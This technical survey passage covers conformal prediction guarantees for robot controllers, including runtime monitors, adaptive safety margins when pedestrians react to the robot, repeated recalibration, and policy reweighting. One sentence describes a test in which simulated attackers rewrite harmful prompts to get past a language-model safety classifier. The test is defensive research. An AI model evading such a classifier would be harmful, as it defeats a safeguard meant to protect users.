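The monitor of Contreras and colleagues is designed to act before the first failure by switching to a cautious controller when several networks disagree. In their main experiment, ten small networks each forecast the pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions, and the score is the variance of the ten forecasts along the direction in which they differ most. The alarm threshold is the 97th smallest of 100 calibration scores, which gives a false-alarm probability of 4/101, or just under 4%, at a single step.

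In familiar conditions, the calibration guarantees only that false-alarm rate. While there is no alarm, the car steers around the average of the ten forecasts without a conformal margin, so no theorem limits the probability of a collision. The engineers could add a margin, which would slow the car somewhat.

The calibration doesn't limit missed alarms in unfamiliar conditions. Once the alarm sounds, the cautious controller is safe as long as the pedestrian doesn't exceed the top speed it assumes and it can still find a plan when it takes over.

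In ten simulations with ordinary pedestrians, the car got past the pedestrian in six, as did the fixed-threshold planner of Lindemann and colleagues. A version without the monitor got past in seven. In the other ten simulations, the pedestrian started running at the car. The monitor missed this change at the first two checks in every run, but detected it at every check from the third on. The car replanned about every 0.2 seconds, so the delay was roughly half a second. In that time the pedestrian can run more than two metres, and a car at its initial speed of 10 metres per second travels five. The pedestrian started about 40 metres ahead of the car on average and changed behaviour after 1.3 seconds, which left plenty of room to react. There would be no room to react if someone stepped off the kerb five metres ahead.

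Calibrating the alarm on failures would limit missed alarms instead of false ones. If engineers have 19 independent recordings of runs that ended in failure and set the threshold at the lowest alarm score among them, the monitor misses a new failure of the same kind with probability at most 5%. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a conformal threshold for a similar purpose, on a robot that must not spill a bottle. A network predicts the probability of failure at each step of a planned sequence of actions, and a fallback controller takes over if that probability reaches the threshold at any step. Recordings of 19 collisions with pedestrians would be hard to obtain outside a simulator, and the 5% bound would not cover kinds of failure missing from the recordings.

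## What can be guaranteed when the controller itself causes the shift?

An adaptive margin needs no model of how people react to a robot, but its guarantee holds only on average over many steps. Engineers who want to bound the failure probability of a single run still face the circular problem described earlier, in which the margin depends on how people walk, which in turn depends on the margin.

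Suppose a robot keeps a margin of 1.5 metres, and its engineers find that 95% of pedestrians stay within 0.6 metres of the forecast. When they reduce the margin to 0.6 metres, the robot passes closer, people step aside more sharply, and covering 95% of them now takes 0.8 metres. The 0.6-metre margin was correct for the old plan but is too small for the new one. Recalibrating to 0.8 metres changes the plan and people's reactions again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this an interaction-driven distribution shift, and they give a rule for updating the margin while preserving the guarantee throughout.

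### Carrying the guarantee over to the next plan

Their method works in episodes. Within an episode, the robot carries out the same plan many times:

1. Start with a margin r that is known to be safe, even if it is very large, and compute the plan for it.
2. Run the plan with n new pedestrians. The score of each run is its largest forecast error.
3. Compute the calibration-conditional threshold q from these scores. It is valid for the plan the robot has just used.
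4. Choose the next margin so that it also covers the change in people's behaviour that the next plan can cause:

r_next ≥ q + β_T × (policy change).

5. Compute the plan for r_next and repeat.

The policy change is the largest difference between the two plans' inputs at any step. β_T, which is unrelated to the confidence parameter β, is the most that a pedestrian's position can change during the T steps per unit of policy change.

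The rule works because the paths that the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would take under the two plans differ by at most β_T times the policy change. The largest forecast error therefore grows by at most that amount, so a pedestrian whose error was at most q under the old plan has an error of at most r_next under the new one. With confidence 1 − β, the next plan is safe in at least a fraction 1 − α of runs, provided the planning problem has a solution. The argument resembles the ∞-Wasserstein margin for external shifts, except that the engineers' change of plan sets the radius.

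The rule is circular because the next plan depends on r_next. One way to resolve this is to try different values of r_next, compute the plan for each, and keep the smallest value that satisfies the inequality. This requires solving the planning problem once per value.

A faster way assumes that the plan's inputs change by at most L_U for each metre of margin. With κ = β_T × L_U, it is enough that r_next ≥ q + κ|r_next − r|, and the smallest solution is

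r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r_next = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

For the robot with r = 1.5, q = 0.6 and κ = 0.5, the next margin is 0.9 metres. If people react to the closer robot and q rises to 0.7, the following margin is about 0.77 metres. The margin stops changing when it equals the threshold measured under the plan that uses that margin.

When q is larger than r, the margin has to grow by more than q − r. With r = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the margin becomes 0.9, because the change of plan may add up to 10 centimetres of error. If κ is 1 or more, every extra centimetre of margin could add at least a centimetre of error, so the inequality has no solution. Shrinking the margin remains valid for any κ, but a large κ makes the steps very small.

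Each episode needs new encounters with the robot, because recordings made under the previous plan are no longer valid. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the shortcut formula for calibration-conditional thresholds. For a 5% miscoverage target and 95% confidence, it requires at least 600 encounters per episode, while the exact binomial sum requires 59. This confidence applies to each episode separately. By Boole's inequality, 99.75% confidence in each of 20 episodes gives at least 95% confidence in all of them together.

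### What the engineers have to know

The rule depends on a valid β_T, which comes from Lipschitz constants. Let L_x and L_u limit how much the robot's next position changes with its present position and its input. Let M_y and M_x limit how much a pedestrian's next position changes with their own position and with the robot's. If people react to the robot's position but not directly to its inputs, then

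β_T = M_x A (1 + M_y + … + M_yᵀ⁻¹), where A = L_u (1 + L_x + … + L_xᵀ⁻¹).

A is the most the robot's own position can change per unit of policy change. The bound grows exponentially with T when M_y or L_x exceeds 1.

In a simulated test by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the input is a car's velocity, and a pedestrian moves away from the car at up to 1 metre per second. With their settings and a distance of at least 0.8 metres between the two, the formula gives a β_T of about 190 over 50 steps. This allows for a 190-metre change in the pedestrian's position when the car's velocity changes by 1 metre per second. But the run lasts only five seconds, so the pedestrian's positions under any two plans can differ by at most 10 metres.

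They acknowledge that the formula can be too conservative and suggest estimating β_T and L_U from data instead. Engineers would compute plans for a range of margins, observe the resulting paths, and use the steepest slope they find. Under some conditions on the data, this gives a valid upper bound with a stated confidence. The estimation is much easier in a simulator than on a street, because the slope compares the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two plans. The range also includes small margins that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

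The starting margin must also be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider this a natural assumption because engineers can usually pick a margin large enough for any plan. But a margin that large may severely limit what the robot can do. A pedestrian running at 4.5 metres per second covers more than 11 metres in the 2.5 seconds of the example, and a robot with an 11-metre margin would have to wait until the person had left.

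The constant L_U is also a problem for obstacle avoidance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that it exists when the planning problem is convex with a unique, well-behaved solution. Planning a path past a pedestrian is not a convex problem, and reducing the margin by one centimetre may switch the best plan from passing on the left to passing on the right. The inputs then jump, and no useful L_U exists. Searching for r_next directly still works because it compares the actual plans, but switching sides adds a large amount to the margin.

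The theorem covers a plan that the robot fixes at the start of a run. If the robot replans at every step, its inputs depend on what the pedestrian does, so engineers can't compare two replanning controllers by comparing two lists of inputs.

### Two simulations

In the car and pedestrian simulation, the forecast by design does not model the pedestrian's reaction to the car. Each episode had 1,000 runs. With the update rule, the margin shrank from its large initial value and settled near 0.78 metres. Coverage stayed at the 90% target, and the plans achieved lower values of the control objective.

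The margins calibrated only once stayed near 0.54 metres, so the plans had even lower control cost, but coverage fell almost to zero. Recalibrating in every episode without adding the term for the policy change also gave coverage near zero in the early episodes, and coverage recovered only after the margin stopped changing.

Coverage probably collapsed so completely because the pedestrian's motion has little randomness. The noise adds up to a standard deviation of only about 0.11 metres in each direction after 50 steps, so a push of a few tens of centimetres moves nearly all the errors past the margin. With more varied pedestrians, coverage would fall less abruptly. The missed forecasts are also less dangerous than they seem, because this pedestrian always moves away from the car.

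The formula with κ should give a margin at least as large as the direct search does, yet in episode 3 the formula gave about 0.78 metres and the search gave 0.80. The difference is small, but κ may have been too low to be a true upper bound.

The simulation of a drone among five others used 200 runs per episode and the same 90% target. The margin fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one episode and to about 1 metre after five. The drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. A margin calibrated once stayed at 1.31 metres, so here the shift made the fixed margin too large instead of too small. No method had any collisions, so the test shows that the rule can remove unnecessary caution but not that it prevents accidents.

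The drone experiment also departs from the theory, because Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.6, while their theorem guarantees that the margin converges only if κ is below 1/3. The limit is 1/3 because a step that widens the margin can multiply its distance from the final value by up to 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 3 for κ = 0.6. The margin still settled because it started at 8 metres and mostly had to shrink, and a shrinking step multiplies the distance by up to 2κ/(1 + κ), which is only 0.75.

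The safety guarantee doesn't require κ to be below 1/3, but it does require 0.6 to be a true upper bound on how strongly the other drones react. Such a bound is hard to establish because their controllers are neural networks.

The experiment also combines the five drones incorrectly. It computes a threshold for each one and uses the largest, with the stated aim of covering all five at once. Each drone then stays within the margin with probability at least 90%, but Boole's inequality only guarantees that the chance of at least one leaving it is at most 50%. Using the largest error over all five drones as each run's score, as Yu and colleagues do, would give the intended guarantee with the same 200 runs.

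### A controller that changes its own model error

The same circularity arises without other agents when the margin covers errors in a learned model of the robot. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* studies safety filters based on control barrier functions, which are positive when the system is safe. The filter changes the intended input as little as possible to keep the barrier function from falling too quickly. A margin r allows for the model's error.

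The paper gives an example in which a correctly calibrated margin makes a safe system fail every time. A state x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the input u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the predicted direction is wrong.

During calibration, the controller always applies u = −0.3, which pushes x up, away from the limit, and every run is safe. The model's largest error during a two-second run stays below about 1.34 in 90% of runs, so the engineers use 1.34 as the margin. The filter now requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x. The model predicts that this will push x up, but it actually pushes x down. In every run, x falls below zero and the model's error exceeds 1.34.

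The example shows that a larger margin can increase the error it is meant to cover, though few engineers would deploy a model with the wrong sign. Each extra unit of margin adds one unit of input, which adds at least two units of model error. κ is therefore at least 2, and the update rule would correctly yield no wider margin.

The paper applies the same update formula to these filters. Because a filter responds to the current state, the policy change is measured as the largest difference between the old and new inputs over all states in a bounded region. This removes the restriction to fixed plans, but only for errors in the robot's own model. β_T again grows exponentially with the length of the run.

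### Recalibrating until the margin stops changing

Binny and Dixit use a simpler procedure that needs no bound on how people react. The robot starts with no margin. In each round, the engineers collect new runs under the current controller, compute a new conformal threshold for each forecast distance, and move the margin towards it. With their smoothing factor of 0.9, the new margin is 90% of the new threshold plus 10% of the old margin. They stop when the margins barely change between rounds.

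If engineers recalibrate the margin on runs that used it and get the same margin back, the calibration runs and a new run come from the same distribution. The runs are then exchangeable, and the ordinary conformal guarantee applies. Until the margin stops changing, engineers have calibrated it on runs from a different controller, so the guarantee does not bound the failure probability.

The early rounds can be dangerous for this reason. Without margins, the controller collided in 43% of runs in the two-agent simulation and 35% in the three-agent one. These collision rates are acceptable in a simulator but not among real pedestrians, where the large starting margin of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues would be better.

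Each round brings the margins closer to a unique final value if L_MPC × L_CP is below 1. This assumes that changing the margin by one unit changes the distribution of runs by at most L_MPC in Wasserstein distance, and that changing this distribution by one unit changes the conformal threshold by at most L_CP.

Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions, but this does not hold for the distance they use. Suppose the errors in one direction are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, and the 1% of people just inside the 95% threshold move 10 centimetres further out. The average movement is one millimetre, but the threshold rises by about three centimetres. The claim holds for the stricter ∞-Wasserstein distance, but the condition on the planner would then have to use that distance too.

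In the simulation with three agents, where the target for misses was 10%, the repeated versions compare with a single calibration as follows:

| Method | Misses | Collisions | Successful runs | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
| Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 13.3 s |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% | 11.9 s |

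Binny and Dixit report a relative improvement in success of up to 9.6%, from 88.5% to 97.0%, for the version that also retrains the forecasting network in every round. Repeated calibration alone reduced misses and collisions, but the agents took longer detours and succeeded no more often. Retraining lets the network learn how the other agents now behave, so the margins can be smaller. However, each round then changes the network as well as the margin, so proving convergence would then require showing that the retrained network changes smoothly with new data.

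Each version stopped after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit continued the version without retraining, its margins started to change again, so the value it had reached was unstable. This could not happen if the product of the constants were below 1, so the theorem's conditions did not hold in this simulation. The low collision rates therefore describe the particular controllers tested, and the engineers could certify one only by freezing it and running new tests.

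### The scenario approach with reactions

The scenario program has the same problem when the sampled paths depend on the plan. Let P_x be the distribution of pedestrian paths when the robot follows plan x. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) calls a plan x* self-consistent if it has the lowest cost among all plans that are safe with probability at least 1 − α under P_{x*}.

A self-consistent plan meets its own chance constraint, but a different safe plan may be better. Suppose the robot waits at a crossing, and people keep walking in front of it. As long as they keep walking, waiting is the best safe plan, so it is self-consistent. If the robot edged forward, people might pause and let it through, but scenarios recorded while the robot waits don't include this.

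Zhu and Han prove that a self-consistent plan exists if, among other conditions, the set of permitted plans is convex and bounded and the distribution changes continuously with the plan. To find it, engineers deploy a plan, record scenarios under it, solve the scenario program to get a new plan, and repeat. The process converges if any change in the current plan changes the next one by at most K times as much, where K is less than 1. K is small when people react weakly to the robot, when the cost function has a sharply defined minimum, and when some plan satisfies the constraint with a margin.

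In each round, the scenario bound covers the new plan only under the distribution caused by the old one. We can correct for this using Zhu and Han's assumption that moving from plan x to plan y changes the failure probability of any fixed plan by at most L_P times the distance between x and y. If the program certifies a 3% failure probability and this product is 2 percentage points, the new plan's failure probability is at most 5% under the distribution it causes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a correction of the same form, but they add it to the margin instead of the failure probability.

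The convergence proof for sampled scenarios assumes that the solution of the scenario program approaches the best plan allowed by the chance constraint as the number of scenarios grows. Zhu and Han's program doesn't meet this assumption, because it enforces every scenario and so becomes more cautious as the number grows. With a single margin as the decision and 2,000 scenarios, it returns the largest recorded error, whose average failure probability is 0.05% rather than 5%. Discarding a fixed share of the scenarios in each round would bring the program closer to the plan that the proof assumes. Without discarding, the process may still settle, but on a more cautious plan than the theorem describes.

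The only test concerned language models, not control. A simple classifier had to block harmful prompts while simulated attackers rewrote their prompts in response to it, following a formula that Zhu and Han had chosen. The classifier and the prompts settled into a stable state within a few rounds.

### Using the designer's own choice rule

All the methods so far treat the reaction to a new controller as unknown and either bound it or wait for it to settle. But the engineers know part of the shift exactly, because they wrote the rule that chooses the inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) uses this knowledge to calculate the weights for weighted conformal prediction.

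The paper considers a designer who fits a model to tested molecules and uses it to choose the next one to test. Similarly, the robot's engineers fit a model to recorded manoeuvres and let an optimiser choose the next one. As in ordinary covariate shift, the outcome of any given manoeuvre has the same distribution as before. But the choice of manoeuvre now depends on the recordings. This is called feedback covariate shift, and the ordinary weights don't account for the dependence.

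To find the correct weight for a recorded manoeuvre, the engineers treat it as the new one and the new one as recorded. They refit the model to all the cases except the recorded one, including the new one, and calculate how likely their rule would then be to choose the recorded manoeuvre. They divide this by the probability of that manoeuvre in the original data. The outcome probabilities cancel because the distribution of outcomes for a given manoeuvre does not depend on who chose it. The calculation is exact, but it requires a rule that chooses at random with known probabilities, and the model must be refitted once for every recorded case.

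These weights give a valid prediction region for a policy that has already been chosen. If engineers use the regions to select a policy, the selection creates a new dependence on the data, and the guarantee fails. *Conformal Policy Control* addresses this selection problem. It starts from a policy known to be safe and an untested, improved one, and caps the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking any action to the safe policy's.

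Suppose the safe policy lets the robot pass quickly in 10% of encounters and slowly in the rest. Quick passes fail 20% of the time and slow ones 1%, so the failure probability is 2.9%. The new policy would pass quickly in 80% of encounters, raising the failure probability to 16.2%. Reweighting 2,000 runs of the safe policy shows that the robot can pass quickly in about 20% of encounters and stay within a 5% failure target. This is twice the safe policy's rate of quick passes, so the limit on the ratio is about 2.

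The method tests limits from the safest to the loosest, and accepts a limit only if the estimated risks of that limit and all safer ones are within the target. Choosing the loosest limit that looks safe, regardless of the safer ones, would favour estimates that are too low by chance. The estimate also assumes that the next case will have the worst possible loss, which has little effect with 2,000 runs. This procedure keeps the average loss within the target for any number of runs, even if risk does not rise steadily as the limit is relaxed.

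The experiments covered medical question answering, selecting training data for a model, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate risk limit even improved the results because it avoided wasting tests on molecules that could not be made.

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out two limitations. The guarantee is marginal, so a particular set of recordings can lead to a policy whose risk exceeds the target. It also requires exact weights, which after many rounds of updating involve a sum over every order in which the data could have arisen, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ orders for 20 recorded cases and one new one. Their alternative approximates the weights and adds a safety margin large enough for all the candidate policies at once. It bounds the probability of choosing a policy that is too risky, but only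 as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

None of these tests involved a physical controller, but the idea extends to whole runs. The probability of a run is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the controller picks its input, given everything so far, and the probability that the robot and the people around it then move as they did. If people respond to the same behaviour in the same way under either controller, the movement probabilities are identical and cancel in the run's weight. The weight is then the product of 20 ratios of input probabilities, and the engineers could correct for people's reactions without modelling them.

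Ordinary MPC can't use this reweighting, because it always applies the input it considers best. A run recorded under the old controller would almost never occur under the new one, so its weight would be zero. The engineers would have to make both controllers choose partly at random, and even then the weights can grow quickly, because the ratios multiply over the run's 20 steps. If the new controller makes each input in a run 1.2 times as likely, the run's weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. For the robot's 2,000 runs and 5% target, the threshold becomes infinite once a new run's weight exceeds about 105, which takes a ratio of only 1.26 at every step.
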